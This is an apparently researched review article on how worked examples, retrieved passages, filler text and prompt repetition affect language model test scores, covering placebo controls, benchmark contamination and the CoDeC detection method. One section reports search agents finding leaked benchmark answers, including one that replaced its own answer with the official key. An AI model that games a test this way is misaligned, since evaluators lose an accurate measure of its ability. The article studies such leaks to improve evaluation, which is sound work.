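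A zero gain could mean that a model ignores the examples. To check this, the researchers replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX", or shuffled all the words. Most scores hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples. This shows that the model didn't need the content, but the content may still have affected its answers, since gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Examples with solutions written by stronger models generally gave higher scores than the usual examples, and occasionally higher scores than no examples, so the models were probably not ignoring them completely.

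A zero gain also doesn't show that a model can't learn from examples. If the model can already solve the problems and the instructions specify the format, the examples add nothing. A task that depends on an unfamiliar rule would be a better test of learning.

### When examples lower the score

Examples can also hurt a model's performance. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on medical exam questions. Examples had been useful in their earlier prompting method for GPT-4, but adding five to the prompt significantly lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions based on US medical licensing exams. On other medical tests, examples usually made little difference or lowered the score.

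The researchers ran each condition three times and kept the prompt otherwise the same, so a change of instructions doesn't explain the drop. However, the model answered 96.0% of the questions correctly without examples, which left only about 50 wrong answers that the examples could correct and more than 1,200 right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Some of the 50 may not have been correctable, because MedQA contains questions with faulty or ambiguous answers.

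Wang, Liang and colleagues (*From Harm to Help*, 2025) found larger losses on a test with much more room for improvement. They tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and on the hardest questions in GPQA. For each question, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and added these to the prompt, along with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

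One example lowered scores on AIME by roughly 6–16%, and three examples lowered them by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three. Scores fell for all five models on both tests, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a loss of 6 points is just two problems. Two of the models had been trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so their training data already included solutions in the style of the examples.

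Wang and colleagues blame two kinds of error. A model may treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy its steps, or fail to transfer a useful strategy. In one case, the example ruled out choosing two neighboring items, while the new question ruled out choosing three chairs in a row. The model wrongly applied the example's stricter rule.

Another of their illustrations, about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, is less convincing. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both add up to 18. This is correct, though Wang and colleagues present it as a rule wrongly copied from an example. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, so it's either 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, but four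 different digits add up to at least 10. The model may still have copied the step without justifying it.

Prompt length may also explain why some examples lower accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) attributes the harm to both distraction and long prompts. When researchers used fewer long examples, so that their total length matched that of the ordinary ones, accuracy recovered to about 68%. But using fewer examples also reduces distraction, so this result doesn't separate the two causes.

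*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports evidence against length as a general explanation. In three small models that process both images and text, the first example alone caused 86–100% of the total loss in accuracy. In another family of small models, the first example did almost no harm, and accuracy fell gradually as more examples made the replies increasingly malformed. Researchers can therefore add examples one at a time to distinguish between causes that produce similar overall losses.

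Models can apparently benefit from the same kind of examples that lowered their scores, as long as they can't copy the solution. Wang and colleagues had models compare an example with the new question, extract the strategies that might transfer, and then solve the question without seeing the example's solution. On AIME, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% with no examples to 48%. An extended version, in which the model also revised its reasoning, raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 12 points. Some of the improvement may come from giving models more chance to think about the question, but the procedure also did better than other methods that use extra computation.

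### What a gain can mean for a reasoning model

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models can improve when a prompt contains many worked examples. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B scored 66.18% with 16 examples and 73.07% with 128. Models without reasoning training were less consistent, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse with more examples.

These results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who also used Qwen3 models, but the examples were different. Chung and colleagues mostly used solutions that came with the datasets, and they did not usually choose examples for their similarity to the question. When they did, the most similar examples gave lower scores than the least similar ones on reasoning tasks, but higher scores on sorting customers' questions to a bank. Similar banking questions usually have the same label, whereas similar mathematics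 problems may need different methods. The losses on AIME may therefore be partly due to a search program that found problems just similar enough to be misleading.

The improvement from 16 to 128 examples also doesn't show that 128 examples are better than none. The first few examples could lower a model's score, and later ones could steadily raise it back to where it was with no examples.

Chung and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of learning rather than pattern matching. Qwen3-14B wrote 24% less reasoning with 128 examples than with 16. They take this as a sign that it had learned the procedures, but it may also have been imitating the length of the solutions in the prompt. Switching off its reasoning lowered its geometry score from 73.07% to 65.76%, but reasoning would probably help on these problems even without examples.

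The effect of example order gives some further support to the idea that models learn from the examples. On reasoning tasks, scores varied more with the order of the examples as their number grew, while order made less difference on simple classification. The researchers then arranged the examples so that each led smoothly to the next, which raised scores by up to 5.42 points with 64 examples. The format and the problems were the same in every order, so neither can explain that improvement. But a better order might help a model either learn a new method or find one it already has. To tell these apart, researchers would need problems whose method the model can't have seen in training, and a comparison between valid and invalid steps.

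## Which changes come from the prompt itself and not from its content?

A retrieved passage or a worked example gives a model information, but it also makes the prompt longer and may move the question further from the instructions or from other evidence. It may show the model how to phrase an answer. It also increases the computation done before the answer, because models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and do a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each one.

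Added text can also reduce a reasoning model's computation by shortening its reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and that longer additions shortened it by 50%. Accuracy fell as a result, mostly on medium and hard problems.

### Splitting the gain in two

Placebo context helps to separate these effects from the effect of the information. The researcher runs a third condition, with the placebo in place of the aid, and splits the gain:

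gain = (score with placebo − score without aid) + (score with aid − score with placebo)

The first bracket is the placebo part and the second is the content part. In an invented example, two models each score 60% unaided and 70% with a passage. With unrelated text of the same length instead, the first scores 54% and the second 68%. The first model's placebo part is therefore −6 points and its content part is +16. The second model's are +8 and +2, so the passage's information contributed very little to its score.

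Farmanfarmaian (2026) split a loss in accuracy this way in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*. Qwen3-4B solved 27.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems unaided, but only 15.5% when the prompt included four wrong solutions to the same problem. Equally long solutions to other problems, used as a placebo, lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with the wrong solutions to the same problem than with the placebo (95% interval −1.8 to +11.8), so the model would probably have done about as badly with any four solutions.

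Length may not have caused the loss. Of the 192 wrong answers the model gave with the placebo, 104 matched an answer from one of the irrelevant solutions. The model also wrote much less when the prompt included solutions, averaging 1,737 tokens with the original four and 8,310 with none.

### Passages about the wrong subject

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) used an early control of this kind in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*. They tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on sentences with a fact left blank, such as a person's birthplace. The mismatched passage answered the same kind of question about a different subject, such as where someone else was born.

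BERT filled in 30.5% of the blanks correctly with no passage, 30.0% with a mismatched one and 63.6% with the right one. Adding a mismatched passage therefore changed the score by −0.5 points (the placebo part), and replacing it with the right one added 33.6 (the content part). The placebo part was this small only when a marker separated the passage from the question. Without the marker, mismatched passages lowered the score by 12.4 points.

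Petroni and colleagues suggest that BERT could recognise unrelated passages because its training had included judging whether one piece of text follows another. It classified 10–14% of the mismatched passages as continuations, compared with at least 94% of the matching ones. Although the average effect of mismatched passages was small, they did change some answers. On the largest set of questions, they turned 3.3% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong.

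A mismatched passage used as a placebo can mislead the model because it contains a plausible wrong answer. If the model copies that answer, the placebo score falls, and the part of the change attributed to content looks larger than it would with neutral text.

Sometimes much of the benefit of retrieved text comes from its presence in the prompt rather than its content. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tested a retrieval system that its author had built around a collection of technical notes. In a control experiment with 57 questions, any well-formed block of text from the collection gave better results than no context, but the experiment did not establish that the specific content mattered.

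### Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer prompt lowers scores even when a model can find everything it needs. They divided short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. In one task, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. The other tasks were GSM8K, HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

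The main experiment tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with essays as filler. To check retrieval, the researchers separately asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact copies. Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems both in short prompts and in prompts with 30,000 tokens of filler, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% in the short prompts to 39.0% in the long ones.

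The paper summarises the losses as 13.9–85%, meaning percentage points, but its detailed results include smaller losses, such as 12.3 points for Llama on GSM8K. Retrieval was also not always perfect. In the case with the largest loss, Llama's accuracy on variable sums fell from 96% to 11%, while its exact recitation fell by 17 points. Failed retrieval probably can't explain most of that loss, but a model that can recite a list when asked may still look up the wrong value while solving a problem.

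The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces, which have no meaning to distract the model. In a further condition, they moved the spaces to the start, so that the evidence came directly before the question. The table gives Llama's score on short prompts, in percent, and the change in points with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Task | Short prompt | Essays between evidence and question | Spaces between evidence and question | Spaces before both |
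|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 |

Distraction and the distance between the evidence and the question caused much of the loss on variable sums but made little difference on MMLU. When the evidence was next to the question and the only filler was spaces, Llama still lost 7–20 points and Mistral 8–17.

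Three larger commercial models were more robust when the researchers put spaces between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained up to 8.6 on GSM8K. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the scoring program probably could not accept the format of many of its replies. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may lose different amounts.

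In a last test, Du and colleagues masked the filler, so the model could not use it, but left a gap in its place. Llama and Mistral still lost 8–50 points at the greatest length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces this loss on other models but disputes that it measures the effect of length. When models had to find a fact among 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, they were right 96–99% of the time if the filler was visible and 48–54% if it was masked. Masking creates long gaps between positions that models never encounter in training, so it may hurt performance in a way that ordinary text of the same length would not.

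Du and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. On an established test of long documents, it raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4 points. Some of Mistral's improvement came from the extra step, because recitation also raised its score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. The new prompt also removes the distracting essays as well as being shorter, so the remedy's success doesn't show how much of the harm came from length.

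If adding a very long retrieved text doesn't improve a model's score, the information in it could still have helped, with the longer prompt lowering the score by the same amount.

### Random documents that seemed to help

Adding irrelevant text can also raise a model's score. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to a question, then added randomly chosen passages. Llama 2 7B scored 56.4% with the right passage alone. Adding one random passage lowered this to 48.6%, but adding 14 raised it to 58.6% when the right passage stayed next to the question. MPT, another small model, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages.

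The gains were larger when a search program chose the passages and the right one might be missing. With four retrieved passages, adding 15 random ones raised Llama 2's score from 18.7% to 25.3%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35%" is this gain of nearly 7 points divided by the lower score. Even sentences made of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues speculated that the extra text kept the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly.

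*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) found a more ordinary explanation after reproducing the effect with the original models and prompt. The prompt told models to answer in at most five tokens and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. It also lacked the chat template, the standard layout that marks the user's and the model's turns. Replies were cut off after 15 tokens.

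Three newer models, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, did best with no random passages even under these conditions. Llama 3 showed a large apparent benefit, rising from 14.6% with the right passage alone to 68.7% with 12 random ones added. But 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by part of the instruction, and the random passages apparently made this failure less common.

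With a chat template, a simpler instruction and room for 100 tokens of output, adding 14 random passages lowered Llama 3's score from 87.0% to 85.1% and Llama 2's from 81.3% to 78.9%. With a second revised instruction, random passages still helped one model slightly, raising Qwen2.5's score from 76.1% to 78.4%. Most of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the baseline score, much as the scoring flaw in GSM8K had exaggerated the gain from worked examples.

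### Filler and repeated questions

Filler text with no content can help when a model must answer without written reasoning, but earlier models didn't benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests with filler before the answer than without it.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the place for the answer, which made two large open models clearly more accurate. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%.

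Filler before the question gave no gain, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to work on a question it has already read. Scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less than ordered ones on Mozart-type questions. The effect isn't universal, since a large Qwen3 model improved slightly on one task but not on addition.

"Meaningless" text used as a placebo can greatly raise or lower a model's scores. Smaller models can also benefit from filler such as spaces, tabs and full stops. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests. But more than 64 padding tokens, which software normally uses to make texts equally long, severely lowered the scores of all but one model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of animals or fruits cut one model's accuracy on multiplication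 from 90.6% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped using the answer format shown in the examples.

Repeating a prompt can improve a model's answers without adding any content. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias gave seven commercial models the whole prompt twice. When the models were told not to reason, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, some of them for the worse.

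The likely reason is that these models process each token using only the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model can't use the question when processing the options. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the entire first copy while processing the second. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show this, such as naming the 25th person in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made a significant difference in only six of 28 cases, perhaps because reasoning often begins by restating the question.

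Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with full stops to the same length, which gave no gain. The difference from Brauer and colleagues' results may come from the models, tasks or prompts. One prompt told the models to ignore the full stops, while the other included solved examples that contained filler.

These results matter for retrieval because a relevant passage often repeats the names and terms in the question. Part of the passage's benefit could come from that repetition, and comparing the passage with a placebo made of dots would not reveal this.

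### Order and format

The arrangement of a prompt can change the score even when the information in it stays the same. In Mazuryk and colleagues' replication, Llama 2 received the right passage along with 18 others on a similar topic that did not contain the answer. It scored 37.9% when the right passage was next to the question, 23.6% when it was furthest away and 18.0% when it was in the middle. Chung and colleagues found that the order of worked examples also matters.

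Formatting can matter still more, even though it gives the model no new facts. When the right passage was the only one in the prompt, adding the chat template raised Llama 3's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5% but lowered Llama 2's from 60.9% to 9.1%. Most of Llama 2's errors with the template were replies that began with a phrase such as "Here is the answer" and reached the 15-token limit before giving the answer. Raising the limit to 100 tokens raised Llama 2's accuracy to 54.7% and Llama 3's to 77.7%.

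### Matching the control to the doubt

Since an aid can raise a score for several reasons, no single control rules them all out:

| Possible explanation for a gain or loss | Control |
|---|---|
| Any text of this length would do the same | Unrelated text of the same length, in the same place |
| Any text of this kind would do | A passage about a different subject, or solutions to different problems |
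| The model had more tokens in which to compute | Dots or numbers between the question and the answer |
| The aid repeated the question | The question given twice, without the aid |
| The aid moved other parts of the prompt | Several orders, with the same parts in each |
| The aid showed the model how to answer | The same clear format instructions and a generous length limit in every condition |
| The model only copied names from the aid | The score that the aid's own text would earn as an answer |

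O'Hare used the last of these. Across ten models, the retrieval system raised the share of correct names in the answers from 26.5% to about 92%. Copying the supplied text word for word would have scored 96.4%, so the rise shows that the models repeated names they had been shown, but not whether they worked anything out.

A placebo always differs from an aid in more than its usefulness. Random text differs from real writing in vocabulary and grammar as well as content. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, acknowledges this about an experiment that replaced solved examples with random text of the same length. Realistic text is closer to the aid, but its own content may mislead the model. Even a placebo with as many tokens as the aid may lead the model to write a longer or shorter answer than the aid would.

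The choice of placebo can reverse the result. Cuconasu and colleagues added 14 passages to the one containing the answer. Llama 2's score rose by 2 points when the added passages were random, and fell by 15 when they were on a similar topic but didn't contain the answer.

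## How do memorised or leaked answers distort the tests, and can examples expose them?

Even a carefully matched placebo can't correct for test answers in a model's training data. A model trained on them may answer from memory with or without an aid. Contamination then raises the unaided score more than the aided one, which shrinks the gain from the aid.

Suppose a model would answer 50 of 100 new questions correctly unaided and 80 with a passage, a gain of 30. Now suppose it has memorised the answers to a random 20 of them. Unaided, it gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, for a total of 60. With the passage, it gets the 20 right and 80% of the others, for a total of 84. The gain is now only 24. In general, if a model has memorised a random share m of the answers and always recalls them, then

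measured gain = (1 − m) × gain on new questions

A researcher might conclude that the model knows the subject well and hardly needs the passage, when it partly just knows the test.

Contamination doesn't always have much effect on test scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that 1–47% of the items in six multiple-choice tests were contaminated. Models generally did significantly better on the contaminated items in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

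*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found that, for 13.8% of them, the top five results contained both a good part of the question's wording and the correct answer. This doesn't prove that any model trained on those pages. But a model with a search tool can find them during the test, which inflates the gain from retrieval, whereas memorised answers reduce it.

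### When a search finds the answer key

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on GPQA, the short factual questions of SimpleQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2–4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent found the official answer and gave it in place of its own wrong one.

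The agents did better on the leaked HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore asked the leaked questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, the leaks added only about half a point to the HLE score. Web access as a whole roughly tripled one agent's score, so copies on Hugging Face explain very little of the gain from searching.

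Other websites may also have leaked answers. When the researchers limited the search to pages published before each test, HLE and SimpleQA scores fell somewhat but stayed well above the scores without search. The newer pages this excluded may have contained copies of the questions, or just useful information. Perplexity's date filter also misses pages that have no recorded date.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks anywhere on the web, using a language model to judge whether each retrieved page gave away the answer. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, on six medical tests. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found leaked answers to 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right. Searching raised its overall score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Excluding the leaked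 questions lowers the score with search to about 85%, so leaks probably account for two or three points of the 15-point gain, if the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.

The paper's headline claim that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% is less convincing. It seems to come from 149 HLE questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on those where its searches returned no suspicious web addresses. A suspicious address, such as one on a dataset website, may not contain the answer. On two of the other tests, the agent did worse on questions with suspicious addresses. The agent found the actual answers to only three of the 149 HLE questions, so those leaks can have added at most 2 points.

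An agent may also find an answer that it doesn't need. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

Anthropic had a similar experience with BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a version with a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them, which may have been too harsh. It also marked three newly found cases on HLE as wrong, which lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The leaks could have had a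 larger effect on HLE if Anthropic had not already been blocking known sources of answers.

### Examples can bring out memorised text

Contamination can also increase the gain from an aid, if the aid helps the model recall what it has memorised. To study this, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (*Memorization in In-Context Learning*, 2024) split items from well-known datasets in two. They gave GPT-4 the first part and the item's label, asked it to complete the item, and counted exact or nearly exact matches with the original as memorised.

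Without examples, GPT-4 reproduced 11–16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 complete items from the same dataset in the prompt, it reproduced 18–63.5%, and with 100 or 200 it reproduced 24–75%. The text of the examples mattered much more than their labels. When examples improved GPT-4's performance on the original task, that performance correlated very strongly with how much it reproduced.

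Some of these matches may not come from memory. The 75% was for WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs such as "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and "Pete is very successful". A model that has seen a few such pairs, and knows that the first sentence implies the second, could work out the second without having memorised it. The examples may have taught GPT-4 this pattern as well as helped it remember. Running the same test on newly written pairs would show how often it can guess the second sentence without having seen it before.

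Niu et al. found evidence that models can use examples without having memorised them. They gave models a random sequence of tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the first sequence again. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters produced the target 93–100% of the time, although such strings almost certainly never appeared in their training data. The models did worse when the tokens were rare, so their training still affected how well they copied. Niu et al. also accept that much of what earlier studies called learning from examples was probably memorisation.

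### CoDeC: using examples as a detector

If a model responds differently to examples from a dataset it has trained on, that difference might reveal contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually makes the next item easier to predict, because it shows the dataset's typical style, vocabulary and structure. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with what the model has memorised.

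The method has four steps:

1. For each text x in the dataset, calculate the average log-likelihood of its tokens, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each one.
2. Put another randomly chosen text from the same dataset before x, and calculate the average for x again.
3. Find the change, Δ(x) = log-likelihood after the other text − log-likelihood alone.
4. Calculate the share of texts that became less likely:

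CoDeC score = number of texts with Δ(x) < 0 ÷ number of texts

Here is an invented example with five texts:

| Text | Alone | After another text | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.10 | −1.90 | +0.20 |
| B | −1.80 | −1.85 | −0.05 |
| C | −2.50 | −2.20 | +0.30 |
| D | −1.60 | −1.75 | −0.15 |
| E | −2.00 | −1.80 | +0.20 |

Two of the five became less likely, so the score is 40%. The size of each change doesn't matter. The model never writes anything, so the method doesn't depend on whether it answers correctly.

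In one case, researchers gave Pythia two problems from GSM8K, which was not in its training data. Pythia assigned a higher probability to most words in a problem about the number of students in a class when a problem about tickets to a ball game came before it. The researchers also tried two physics abstracts from Pythia's training data. Placing one before the other made nearly every word in the second less likely, even though they covered similar subjects.

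Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. They measured its accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for a method that uses only how well the model predicts the text and 78.5% for one that uses only the least likely tokens. A third method, which also accounts for how far ordinary file compression can shrink the text, reached 89.6%.

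This is an impressive result, but some of the separation may reflect differences in the type of text. The training datasets were mostly large, general collections such as Wikipedia, GitHub and scientific papers. Many of the unseen datasets were benchmarks with a uniform format, where one example reveals a lot about the next. The unseen group also included a computer's system log and messages from the researchers' workplace.

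Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, gives a fairer comparison because the dataset stays the same. Fine-tuning four models on individual datasets, including some that the models had never seen, raised the score above 90% every time.

### What does a high CoDeC score show?

A high score doesn't show that the model has seen the particular questions in a test. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on some MMLU questions, its score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on shortened or reworded questions raised the score for the originals too. After the MMLU training, the score also rose slightly for other question-answering tests, but not for unrelated books. The researchers present this breadth as an advantage, because training on close variants of a test can also inflate results.

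OLMo 7B's training history supports this broader interpretation. The model's scores for its training datasets had nearly reached their final level after 10,000 of 477,000 training steps, when it had processed only about 2% of its training text. It had probably not yet seen most of the texts used to calculate the scores, so it had apparently become familiar with the kind of text rather than memorised each item.

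Qwen2.5's developers deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training questions but left out those that overlapped heavily with the test. CoDeC gave a small version of the model a score of 100% on the training questions and only 27% on the test questions. Zawalski and colleagues take this as confirmation that CoDeC works. But if training on some questions raises the score for similar unseen ones, as it did with MMLU, the test score should have been higher. Perhaps this effect is stronger when a model is fine-tuned on a single dataset than when the dataset is mixed into a vast amount of other text.

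A low score doesn't rule out contamination either. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 45% on the same GSM8K training questions. The researchers suggest large models rely less on memorisation because they can learn more general skills.

The CoDeC paper offers several explanations for why the method works. The model may already know the dataset's typical style, or the added text may disrupt memorised sequences. The paper also compares an example in the prompt to a small amount of further training, which helps less when a model has already learned the data. Finally, it suggests that the model's predictions for memorised text are finely tuned, so any disturbance makes them worse. Familiarity with the style can explain why an example stops helping, but not why it lowers the likelihood of the text. Because CoDeC counts only cases where the likelihood falls, explaining its results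 also requires some form of disruption.

That seems to conflict with Golchin and colleagues' finding that examples help GPT-4 reproduce memorised text, but the experiments differ. Golchin and colleagues used at least 25 examples, which also showed the model what kind of completion they wanted. CoDeC usually adds one text without any instruction, and it can detect a drop in probability too small to change what a model would write.

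Unseen datasets can score as high as 60%, either because they resemble the training data, as product reviews and news articles do, or because they are so varied that a random example is little more than noise. When the researchers mixed four unrelated datasets that each scored below 20%, the mixture scored around 50%. They treat scores above 80% as a warning and scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous, and they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

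That comparison is essential for models such as GPT-OSS 20B, which scored over 99% on every dataset. Its chat and reasoning training had made it repeatedly predict the end of the text and the start of a conversation, so its predictions got worse even when the added text was identical to the text being tested.

Another check used problems from different years of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For six models, median scores were 5–15 points lower on problems from recent years, which were less likely to be in the training data. But comparisons over time can be misleading. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that whether a model's performance declines after its training cutoff depends heavily on how researchers write the questions, even from the same source material.

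CoDeC also requires the probability of each token in a supplied text, which many commercial services don't provide. The researchers say one can estimate these probabilities from repeated outputs, but less precisely.

Correctly detecting that a test appeared in a model's training data may be weak evidence that the model memorised the answers. Zawalski and colleagues advise using only the parts of a test that would certainly have appeared in training, such as the questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, several models had high detection scores for the problems, but all had fairly low scores for the solutions. A model that has seen only the problems may still have to work out the answers.

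## How is credit divided when several aids are combined?

Developers rarely use one aid at a time. A typical system might search for passages, add examples, prompt the model for step-by-step reasoning and then check the answer. How much each aid helps depends on which others are already in place.

Medprompt, an early example of combining several aids, is a prompting method for GPT-4. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used it to combine three techniques for answering medical exam questions. For each question, a search program found similar questions with known answers to use as examples. GPT-4 had written the reasoning for these examples itself. GPT-4 then answered the question several times with the options in different orders, and its most common answer was used as the final one.

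On MedQA, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy by 9 points, to just over 90%. The researchers added the techniques one at a time and reported gains of 2.2 points from examples, 3.4 from reasoning and 2.2 from voting. They warned that the order matters. If reasoning already corrects some of the errors that voting would have corrected, voting will seem less useful when added last than when added first. The reported gains come from only one of the six possible orders.

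The paper also says that the techniques can have "synergistic effects", meaning they achieve more together than separately. A single sequence of additions can't show this, because it doesn't measure each technique alone. The gains at each step also apply only to GPT-4, and examples later lowered o1-preview's scores.

### A grammar book in two parts

With only two aids, every combination is easy to test. Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with about 130 speakers, so language models have seen almost none of it in training. An earlier benchmark had shown that models could translate Kalamang with a grammar book in the prompt. To find out which part of the book was responsible, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated its example sentences, which come with English translations, from its explanations of the grammar.

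They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which measures the overlap of letters and words with a correct translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

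For translation into Kalamang, the explanations add 11.6 points if they come first (22.6 − 11.0) but only 3.6 if the sentences are already there (34.4 − 30.8). The sentences add 19.8 points first and 11.8 second. Separately, the two parts gain 11.6 + 19.8 = 31.4 points, but the whole book gains only 23.4. The interaction is the difference:

interaction = 23.4 − 31.4 = −8.0

A negative interaction means that the aids overlap, so each is worth less when the other is present.

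The Shapley value averages an aid's contribution over both orders:

explanations: (11.6 + 3.6) ÷ 2 = 7.6

sentences: (19.8 + 11.8) ÷ 2 = 15.8

These add up to 23.4, the gain from the whole book. By this measure, the explanations deserve about a third of the credit.

Aycock and colleagues give the explanations much less credit. Their paper emphasises a comparison with another version of the sentences, in which each has three labelled lines: the Kalamang, a gloss and the English. A gloss gives the meaning or grammatical role of each part of a word. For "The dog has bitten the fish", it marks the word for "fish" as the object. This version scored 33.7, only 0.7 points below the whole book, and they conclude that the explanations add no significant advantage.

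The sentences that scored 30.8 also had glosses, but in the book's original layout, without labels. The 0.7-point difference is therefore between the whole book in its original layout and sentences in a clearer one. A fairer test would add the explanations to the clearly labelled sentences. The result also depends on counting the glosses as part of the sentences, although they contain grammatical information. Without glosses, the labelled sentences scored only 26.6.

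### What the explanations contributed

The explanations contain Kalamang words as well as rules. One passage mentions that *leng* means "village" and *lenget* means "villager". About 35% of the distinct words in the correct Kalamang translations appear in the explanations, and 41% appear in the sentences. Across 17 kinds of prompt, the share of these words found in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation in scores.

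Another prompt supports the idea that the words matter more than the rules. It described the grammar of Kalamang and English in general terms, such as whether each language has definite articles, without giving any Kalamang text. With this prompt alone, the model scored 10.8, slightly worse than with no help.

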